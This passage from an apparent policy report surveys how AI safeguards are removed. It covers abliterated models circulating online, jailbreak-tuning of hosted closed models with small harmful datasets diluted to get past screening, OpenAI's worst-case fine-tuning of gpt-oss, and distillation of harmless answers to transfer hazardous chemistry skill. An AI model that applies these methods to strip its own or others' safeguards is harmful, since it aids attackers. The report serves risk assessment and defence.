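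O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it, so the model adds little. This is persuasive when the person needs a single fact from an abstract, but less so when the model works as an agent that can search hundreds of papers, compare their methods and explain them to a beginner. People increasingly use these models this way.

The 10,000 steps are also less of a barrier than they sound. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect the data to be the bottleneck. The people who built the collection of biology texts and test questions used in the experiment reported spending more than $200,000 on it, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help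 to assemble a similar one. That is much more than the cost of removing refusals from an ordinary model, which can be less than $200. But if the first attacker published the result, later attackers would not have to pay that cost again.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It works on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text or agreeing to harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. This gap is serious because hacking is the ability that has caused the most alarm about recent open-weight models.

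Filtering a model's training data leaves a gap in its knowledge, and unlike a filter on a provider's servers, that gap is part of the weights. A closed model trained this way would still lack the knowledge if a customer fine-tuned it or a thief copied it. Data filtering is therefore one of the few safeguards whose strength hardly depends on whether the developer publishes the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

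Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI used its own training methods to make the larger one as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

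Wallace and colleagues first gave the model further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its score on a difficult science test held steady. An attacker without the budget for anything more elaborate could still have taken this step.

They spent most of their effort on raising the model's abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, some about laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles that involve breaking into a prepared system. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

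In biology, the altered model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 by three to five points. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It did much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The extra training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early.

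OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for example by giving a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI said its internal safety group had concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach this level in either field, and it published the weights. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a little biological capability to what open-weight models already offered.

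This experiment measures how much an altered model can do, whereas a refusal rate measures how willing the published model is to help. Capability matters more here because a determined attacker will use a model already altered to comply. One biology test asked long-form questions about creating a biological threat. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline. A developer that reported only refusals would have called the model safe on that test.

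A low refusal rate can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that answers every request may be too weak to help anyone cause serious harm. TamperBench partly addresses this problem by requiring the altered model to keep its general ability, but it doesn't measure whether the original model was capable of anything dangerous. OpenAI's test does, but it took much more work and covered only one model.

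OpenAI was judging its own product, and a favourable result allowed it to release the model. Even so, the comparison probably overstated how much harmful capability gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm or give them the same tools. However, they acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, and that a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss.

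The study also complicates the case for data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. To check the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues cite this as a failure of filtering and suggest that success may depend on the details of how developers filter. But halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing nearly all of it, so the result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports how much it removed.

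The reassuring conclusion about gpt-oss applies to the models of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. The study's method remains more useful than its result, because a developer can repeat it on each new model before publishing the weights.

### Modified models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified. In July 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. In May of that year, WYSU reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on the site, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study of 8,608 model repositories on the site, described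 a growing number of models altered to bypass safeguards.

These counts use different definitions and measure uploads, not users. The same model can appear many times in different sizes and file formats, and an uploader can label a model "uncensored" even if they removed its safeguards poorly. Still, the counts show that removing safeguards has become a routine hobby, and that the next user often only has to download the modified model.

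The altered models include some of the most capable open-weight ones. Stokel-Walker found versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek's V4.1 on Hugging Face, several of them advertised for offensive hacking. The creator of one GLM-5.3 version claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, and in early October it removed a GLM-5.3 version whose name indicated that purpose. Another version by the same creator stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one and left others.

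Paid services also remove the need for suitable hardware. In September 2026, the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a startup in Palo Alto began selling access to a version without many of the usual safeguards, Gizmodo reported. SC Media reported that customers can use it through a web browser or an API. The company says that it helps defenders imitate attackers, while critics warn of misuse. The arrangement is partly open and partly closed, because the startup could monitor its customers and cut them off, as any provider can, but Z.ai has no say in whether it does.

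There is much less evidence about what people do with these models, because someone who runs one at home leaves no record with a provider. WYSU describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended abliteration software to someone planning scam calls. These anecdotes can't show how common misuse is, or whether the models gave these people anything they could not have found elsewhere.

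Independent testing confirms that the labels are often accurate. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, reports on a pilot benchmark that found almost no safeguards left in abliterated open-weight models. The models also have legitimate users. Security researchers need software that will write attacks so they can test defences, and WYSU quotes an academic who says police could use an altered model to simulate terrorist plots. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular abliteration tool, argues that a few large companies otherwise decide what everyone may ask. His argument is about who should have such models and doesn't bear on how easy they are to make.

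### The largest open models

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far less capable than the ones that worry governments. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of attacks on two larger models. After fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B had a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a score of 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. OpenAI's removal of nearly all refusals from gpt-oss, an even larger model, is further evidence that safeguards can be removed from larger models too.

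Some evidence from the leading open-weight models also suggests that greater size has not made refusals hard to remove. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that model probably the most capable open-weight one at its release in June 2026 and its safeguards "mixed". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai planned to use the two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen its safety controls. Anthropic's researchers nonetheless found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once they had removed its safety restrictions, according to Stokel-Walker.

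It is less clear how much of a large model's ability remains after its safeguards are removed. TamperBench checks this mainly with exam-style questions, but the most dangerous uses of a model like GLM-5.3 involve working for hours on a task such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a browser. An edit that lowers an exam score by a point or two might reduce performance more over a long chain of steps, or not at all. Anthropic's tests show that GLM-5.3 will agree to help once its safeguards are removed, but measuring how much ability it loses would require running the original and modified versions on the same long tasks.

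The cost of removing a large model's refusals is also uncertain. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget of at least $1 million, but most of that effort went into adding abilities, and they did not report the cost of removing refusals separately. The exact figure hardly matters for small models because the price is so low, but for the largest models it could determine whether an individual can remove the refusals or has to wait for someone else to publish a version without them.

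The biggest gap in the evidence concerns data filtering, the defence with the best results, which O'Brien and colleagues tested only on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Those models were weak even for their size and had no training as chatbots or agents. Casper and colleagues ask whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much more extensive filtering. A capable model might pick up a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter missed, or work it out from harmless ones. It would also be better at using whatever an attacker put in the prompt. To find out, a developer would have to train a leading model on filtered data and let outsiders attack it. The developer would learn whether the filter had worked only after paying for the training.

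## Experiments on hosted fine-tuning of closed models

Hosted fine-tuning gives a provider several chances to stop an attack, because the customer has to send the provider the training data and use the finished model on the provider's servers. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, researchers still removed the refusals of well-known closed models, for less than a dollar to about $50. OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service, and the remaining services cover models that are smaller or older than the providers' best.

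### From upload to deployment

Google's service follows the usual steps. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of examples, preferably at least 100 to 500, and chooses a Gemini model to train. The customer can also set how many times the training runs through the examples, how much the model changes at each step, and how many parameters can be adjusted. Google then runs the training and hosts the finished model.

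Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), works in much the same way. Its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes how AWS makes a private copy of the original model for each customer and trains that copy. One customer's training therefore doesn't affect the version everyone else uses.

A provider can intervene at four points. Before training, it can scan the uploaded examples and reject a file that contains harmful ones. After training, it can test the model with harmful requests and withhold a model that complies. It can also monitor the customer's later use of the model and act on the customer's account, applying the same external safeguards as for any hosted model.

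These checks miss different things. A provider that scans training data has to guess how the data will change the model. Testing the finished model shows the change directly, but only for the requests in the test. Monitoring can reveal actual misuse, though by then the customer may already have the harmful answer.

Providers also run some checks for other reasons. Google offers an automatic evaluation after training, but its sample code scores the model's fluency, which helps the customer judge quality but not safety. Google's account checks are more relevant to safety. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, since November 2026 companies that resell access to Gemini can label each request with an anonymous code for the person who sent it. Google can then act against one abuser without cutting off all the company's customers.

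### Ten harmful examples

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, in August 2023. It later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. Later in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford tested whether customers could use the service to remove the model's safeguards. For comparison, they ran the same tests on Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta.

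Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that they first trained both models on ten openly harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Both models then complied with most harmful requests, including requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although none of the ten examples covered those subjects. Qi and colleagues concluded that the training had removed the models' refusals and exposed behaviour that was already there. The later experiments on downloaded models support this explanation.

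They also tried examples with no openly harmful content, which moderation tools did not flag. Between 10 and 100 of these were enough to make a model answer a wide range of harmful requests. Training the models on popular datasets that researchers use for ordinary purposes also weakened the safeguards, though by less, as harmless data later did in TamperBench.

The policy brief argues that removing a model's safeguards is as easy and cheap through a fine-tuning service as with downloaded weights. It advises policymakers to focus more on how people use models, information sharing and risk reduction than on whether a model is open or closed.

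The experiments support this argument for refusals, because the same small set of examples overcame them in both models. They support it less well for overall risk, because the altered GPT-3.5, unlike the altered Llama 2, stayed on servers where its developer could monitor and stop its use. The paper advises overseeing how people use models. This is much easier when a provider runs the model, so the distinction the paper tries to downplay affects whether its advice can work.

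GPT-3.5 was also a weak model by today's standards, and OpenAI scheduled customers' fine-tuned versions of it and GPT-4 to shut down on October 23, 2026. The brief still shows that a closed model can have safeguards as fragile as an open one's if the provider lets customers train it and does little to check the data or the result.

### FAR.AI's tests of stronger models

By 2025 some providers were screening training data, so the 2023 results no longer showed what a customer could do. That February, researchers at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) compared these with a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from DeepSeek, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 built on Meta's Llama.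 The researchers tried jailbreak prompts on the full 671-billion-parameter R1 but did not fine-tune it.

The researchers used jailbreak-tuning, the method that later did best in TamperBench, on all four models, but the amount of data varied. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku, screened customers' uploads, so the researchers used only 100 harmful examples for each of the models they hosted and mixed them with thousands of harmless ones. Google did not block harmful data, and Gemini received 5,000 harmful examples. The DeepSeek model received 1,500 harmful examples and as many harmless ones.

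Before training, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 0.06 on StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale that TamperBench also uses. Afterwards, all four scored above 0.80 and rarely refused, so the closed models ended up about as compliant as the open one. The training data differed too much to tell which company's model was hardest to alter.

One version of the DeepSeek model scored above 0.93 and refused only 1.7% of requests, but Murphy and colleagues read its answers and found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. They discarded that version and checked by hand that the one they reported usually gave detailed answers.

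In July 2025, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues) extended the work to nine closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although two of the nine were only partially tested because of the expense. The main attacks used 100 harmful examples and made three passes through the data. Each fine-tuning job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for a small open-weight model on Nvidia H100 chips.

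The cost rose from 20 cents in 2023 to $50, probably in part because screening meant the researchers also had to pay for training on thousands of harmless examples. Fifty dollars is still a trivial sum for anyone planning a serious crime.

The most effective form of jailbreak-tuning brought every model it was fully tested on close to the maximum score. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was much less effective, and GPT-4o scored only about 0.35. Training GPT-4o to comply when requests came in a particular form raised its score to 0.7 or more. In TamperBench, however, plain fine-tuning of downloaded models was almost as effective as the best attack. The two studies used different models and amounts of harmful data, but the contrast suggests that screening made the simplest attack less effective, and that a more skilled attacker could make up the difference.

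Because Google did not screen training data, Murphy and colleagues could measure this more directly. They trained two Gemini models entirely on harmful examples, then repeated the training with a mostly harmless set like the ones they had used elsewhere. The purely harmful data made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than the mixed data did, but for the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was only 10 to 20 points. Screening that forces attackers to dilute their data would therefore have protected the older model considerably and the newer one much less. Several other newer models also seemed easier to alter than their predecessors.

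To see whether the training damaged the models' abilities, the researchers tested four OpenAI models on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. Three scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, but GPT-4.1 mini scored worse after every kind of fine-tuning they tried. This is reasonable evidence that an attacker can usually keep a model's general knowledge intact, but it covers only OpenAI's models and, like TamperBench, relies on an exam instead of long tasks.

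The experiments also cast doubt on Anthropic's claim, in its announcement *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, that its fine-tuning method preserved the Claude 3 models' low risk of harmful outputs. Claude 3 Haiku was among the models that scored above 0.80, so the claim did not hold for someone trying to remove the safeguards, though it may have held for businesses training the model on their own support records.

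### Which checks could have worked

Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025) that screening training data alone cannot reliably prevent misuse, because data that looks harmless can still introduce harmful behaviour.

Limits on training might help preserve safeguards. In tests on two small open-weight models, Murphy and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples, the size of each adjustment to the weights and the number of passes through the data. Raising any of these generally made the model more harmful. Gentle enough training did little damage whatever the attack, but with stronger settings as few as ten harmful examples could remove nearly all refusals. Strict limits would make the service less useful to honest customers.

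Filtering the fine-tuned model's answers looks more promising. Murphy and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that a simple output filter would have stopped the attacks they used on all three closed models, though they warned that more sophisticated attacks might get past it. They also complained that developers barely seemed to be trying to defend their fine-tuning services.

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the training changes the weights of a private copy but does not affect a filter on the provider's servers. The closed models' safeguards were as easy to remove in these tests as the open model's partly because the providers had not used such a filter, which is an advantage only a provider has.

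In their July paper, Murphy and colleagues urged companies to treat releasing any fine-tunable model as releasing an equally capable "evil twin" with no safeguards. They recommended that, before offering a model to customers, companies test what it could do if every safeguard failed. Assuming an evil twin is sensible when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to offer at all, but it exaggerates the similarity between open and closed models, because the provider of a closed model can still filter the fine-tuned model's answers or delete the model.

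### What customers can fine-tune now

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It cut off new customers in May 2026, then on July 2 cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will end all new jobs on January 6, 2027. OpenAI has also scheduled GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions for retirement on January 14, along with customers' fine-tuned versions. Someone who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will therefore have about a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity for longer.

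OpenAI's best models were already unavailable for fine-tuning. According to an April reply on the company's developer forum, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), OpenAI's documentation listed no GPT-5 models for fine-tuning. By May, the only choices were versions of GPT-4.1 and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, according to a customer in the forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*.

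OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons for the closure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions. OpenAI said that writing a better prompt had become cheaper and faster than training, so fewer customers needed the service. The quoted passages do not mention safety. The closure came after the FAR.AI experiments, but that timing is not evidence that they influenced it.

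An OpenAI model can also remain available for fine-tuning elsewhere. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, advertised that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It planned to accept training jobs for GPT-4o until at least the end of September and to keep customers' versions running until March 31, 2027, over two months after OpenAI's own shutdown. But customers had to sign up by the end of March 2026, so anyone OpenAI turned away in May was too late to sign up with Microsoft.

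Reports about whether customers could fine-tune Gemini 3 models conflicted during 2026, mainly because Google was expanding its fine-tuning service and the reports described different months. In April, a customer wrote on Google's developer forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, that their product ran on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro and they could not find a Gemini 3 model to replace it. By June, Google was apparently offering fine-tuning to selected customers, since another forum user posted an *Allowlist request* to try it on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

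According to its release notes, Google made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite on October 19, 2026, and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. All four belong to its faster and cheaper Flash range. The notes describe at length the features of four Gemini 4 models introduced between October 13 and November 18, but they include no offer of fine-tuning for any of them and no explanation for its absence. Google Cloud had scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro for retirement on October 16, so its customers apparently can no longer fine-tune a model from the larger Pro range.

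AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, and only in AWS's Oregon data centres. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Amazon classed the model as "Legacy" there on March 10, 2026, which ruled out new fine-tuning jobs, and withdrew it on September 10. Sawers's May 2026 statement that businesses could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon was therefore mistaken, or at least out of date.

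Sample code from Anthropic for fine-tuning through Amazon, however, names the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 as the base model. Amazon's list does not include that model, but the list still showed Claude 3 Haiku in July, months after new fine-tuning jobs on it had ended, so it may be out of date about other models too. Amazon may offer Haiku 4.5 to some customers, or the sample code may be wrong. Neither document lists Anthropic's most capable models as available for fine-tuning.

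Amazon also sells fine-tuning of its own Nova models, and AWS lists Nova Micro, Lite and Pro and the newer Nova 2 Lite. Customers can train Nova 2 Lite by rewarding good answers as well as by supplying examples, according to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*. A separate service, Nova Forge, allows deeper changes, such as those Reddit made to build a moderation system. VentureBeat reported Amazon's claim that Nova 2 Lite matched or beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 of 15 benchmarks, which would make it a capable small model but not a leading one.

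In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was retiring several Nova models, including Nova Premier, to concentrate on a single leading model. Moore (2026) reported in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* that the new model, Ergo, arrived in December with open weights. Anyone can therefore train it on their own machines, without the checks that Amazon can apply to Nova.

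| Provider | Models in the FAR.AI tests | New fine-tuning jobs in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and "mini" versions | Recent existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Haiku withdrawn; Claude Haiku 4.5 uncertain |
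| Amazon | None | Nova 2 Lite and some older Nova models |

### Applying the results to current models

Unrestricted fine-tuning would probably remove the refusals of a current leading model too. FAR.AI's method worked on every closed model the group tested, and newer models were often easier to alter. OpenAI's own training removed nearly all refusals from gpt-oss.

But an attacker can use this weakness only if the provider offers fine-tuning for the model. Customers cannot buy it for Gemini 4, and public documents do not list it for the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic. For those models, the claim that outsiders cannot alter the weights is more accurate in December 2026 than it was in early 2025, when customers could fine-tune GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main products. The change came from decisions about which services to sell. OpenAI cited falling demand, so it could presumably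 reverse its decision if demand returned.

Google's fine-tuning service deserves the most attention now. Google uses Gemini 3.8 Flash by default in CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs software security flaws, although the company has stronger models. Only approved customers can use versions of Google's Gemini 4 models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, but any Google cloud customer can apply ordinary fine-tuning to 3.8 Flash. The FAR.AI experiments cannot show whether fine-tuning would remove the model's safeguards in practice, because Google may have added screening or output filters since 2025.

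A useful test would repeat those experiments on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Nova 2 Lite, with Google's and Amazon's permission. It would also need to measure how long someone could keep misusing an altered model before the provider noticed and closed the account. Qi and colleagues and FAR.AI instead counted how many harmful requests an altered model answered, and a customer can send all 60 StrongREJECT prompts in a few minutes.

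That delay matters more for some crimes than for others. Someone who wants a single set of instructions needs the model only once, but someone who wants help breaking into companies over several months has to keep returning to the provider's servers, leaving records each time. For the second attacker, a fine-tuned closed model is much riskier to use than an abliterated open one, even if both comply with every request.

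Such an attacker also has less reason to use a closed model. Hosted fine-tuning gives an advantage only if the altered model is more capable than anything available for download. GPT-4o may have offered that in 2024. Attackers can now choose between models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and large open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which are already circulating with their safeguards removed. Testing both on the same hacking tasks, without safeguards, would show whether hosted fine-tuning still gives attackers a more capable model. If it doesn't, they would have little reason to pay a provider that can monitor them.

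## Distillation: experiments and recorded campaigns

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can use it only on the provider's servers, but someone who distils the model gets a separate one on their own machines, which the provider cannot monitor or withdraw. US companies and government agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling leading closed models on a very large scale. An experiment has shown that a closed model's harmless answers can pass on part of a dangerous skill. It is much less certain how close the laboratories' copies come to the originals.

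### What the copy inherits

Distillation once had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to possible outputs. An API usually returns only the teacher's text, so people who rely on one fine-tune the student on that text, much as they would on answers written by human experts.

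The copier starts with a student model that already has general abilities, possibly one downloaded for free. They give the teacher model prompts that call for skills the student lacks, throw out the poor answers, and train the student on the rest. The student improves most on tasks that resemble the prompts. The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, then reward the student for the ones that score well.

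Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces help anyone copying the model because they show the student model how to reach an answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's measurements of this effect. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 71.8% when trained only on summaries of the reasoning. The article doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so it is unclear what share of the improvement the summaries prevented.

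The original model's external safeguards cannot pass to the copy, because they are separate software on the provider's servers. Its trained refusals can carry over if the copier includes examples of them in the training data, but a copier who wants a model that is better at programming has little reason to keep them. Distillation might also weaken refusals that the model being trained already had, since fine-tuning on harmless data did so in the experiments on both downloaded and hosted models. The copier can also add new refusals afterwards, so the copy's safety depends mainly on the copier's choices.

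### Learning a dangerous skill from harmless answers

Someone who trains their own model on a safeguarded model's outputs may be able to teach it something dangerous without making any dangerous requests that the provider could refuse. Researchers from Anthropic, Scale AI and the research training programme MATS tested this in a hazardous area of chemistry (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*).

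The researchers' main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The students were abliterated versions, downloaded from Hugging Face, of four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. These students would attempt the harmful tasks but did them worse than Claude could, while Claude would normally refuse.

For most of the experiments, the researchers had the teacher answer 5,000 harmless chemistry questions. They removed questions about substances with a plausible harmful use, so that any improvement would come from harmless material alone. After fine-tuning the students on the answers, they gave them eight harmful tasks and calculated how much of the gap between student and teacher the training had closed:

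*Share of gap recovered* = (student after training − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

Suppose the student scores 1 before training and 1.8 afterwards, and the teacher scores 3. The student has closed 0.8 points of the 2-point gap, or 40%. To get the teacher's real score on the harmful tasks, the researchers used a jailbroken version of Claude.

Of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most of the gap, 38.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B recovered the least, 24.7%. Two comparisons tested whether the students could do as well without Claude's answers. Each student trained on questions and answers it had written itself in one comparison, and on open-source chemistry textbooks in the other. Both comparisons used roughly as much text as the main experiment, but they produced only small gains or made the student worse, so neither source was a substitute for Claude's answers.

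A stronger teacher helped considerably. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model closed 71.1% of its original gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (not with Opus itself), and on one task it clearly beat Sonnet. An open-weight model can therefore become more dangerous after its release as better teachers become available, even if its developer changes nothing. More data also helped, though unevenly. On some tasks the student kept improving up to 10,000 examples, while on others it stopped improving at about 500.

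The subject of the questions also mattered. In a separate comparison, answers from the closest harmless subject recovered 33.7% of the gap, and answers about biology recovered 16.9%. All the answers were similar in length and format, so the student was not just picking up Claude's style. Kaunismaa and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because defenders might need to restrict only the subjects closest to the dangerous one.

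Refusing harmful requests still gave some protection, cutting the student's gain by about a third. When the researchers trained the student on openly harmful answers, which a provider's safeguards should block, it recovered 50.9% of the gap. A newer teacher made more difference than the safeguards did, since the student gained more from Claude 4 Opus's harmless answers than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful ones.

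Stricter filters did not solve the problem. A demonstration system with classifiers refused 99.92% of the original harmless questions, but it answered a different set of harmless questions, and those answers worked about as well as an unguarded model's. Blocking the second set too would have meant refusing ordinary questions about everyday products. The researchers suggest checking who customers are before giving them access to advanced scientific help.

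Another AI model scored each answer by comparing it step by step with reference answers. Human experts judged 120 pairs of answers on four of the tasks, and the grader's judgments matched theirs 88% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 72% of the time. When the researchers planted serious mistakes in good answers, the grader lowered the score for only about half of them. In this kind of chemistry a single mistake can ruin the result, so a student that recovers 39% of the gap on the grader's scale may give much less than 39% of the practical help.

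The experiment also does not test whether refusals survive distillation, because the student models had none to begin with. It shows that someone can transfer some of a closed model's knowledge to an open model that does not refuse, using a few thousand questions that a provider would struggle to recognise as dangerous.

### The campaigns Anthropic has reported

Commercial distillation involves far more data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

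Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used services that resell access. These services spread requests across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it identified the laboratories from network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

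The laboratories mostly wanted help with programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind completed ones. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic said that people affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The number of exchanges had grown much larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories.

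| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Main method described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Prompts that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passing customers' requests to Claude and saving some exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passing selected customers' requests to Claude and extracting its reasoning |
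| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collecting Claude's reasoning and using Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Buying saved conversations from resellers |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Running a resale service through a shell company |

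The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. Alibaba's later count averages more than twice as many exchanges a day as its earlier one, possibly because the campaign grew or because Anthropic recognised more of it. The five counts cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which laboratory relied most on Claude.

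Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending some customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own models' work. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained live passwords and surveillance data that the customers presumably never meant to send to a US company.

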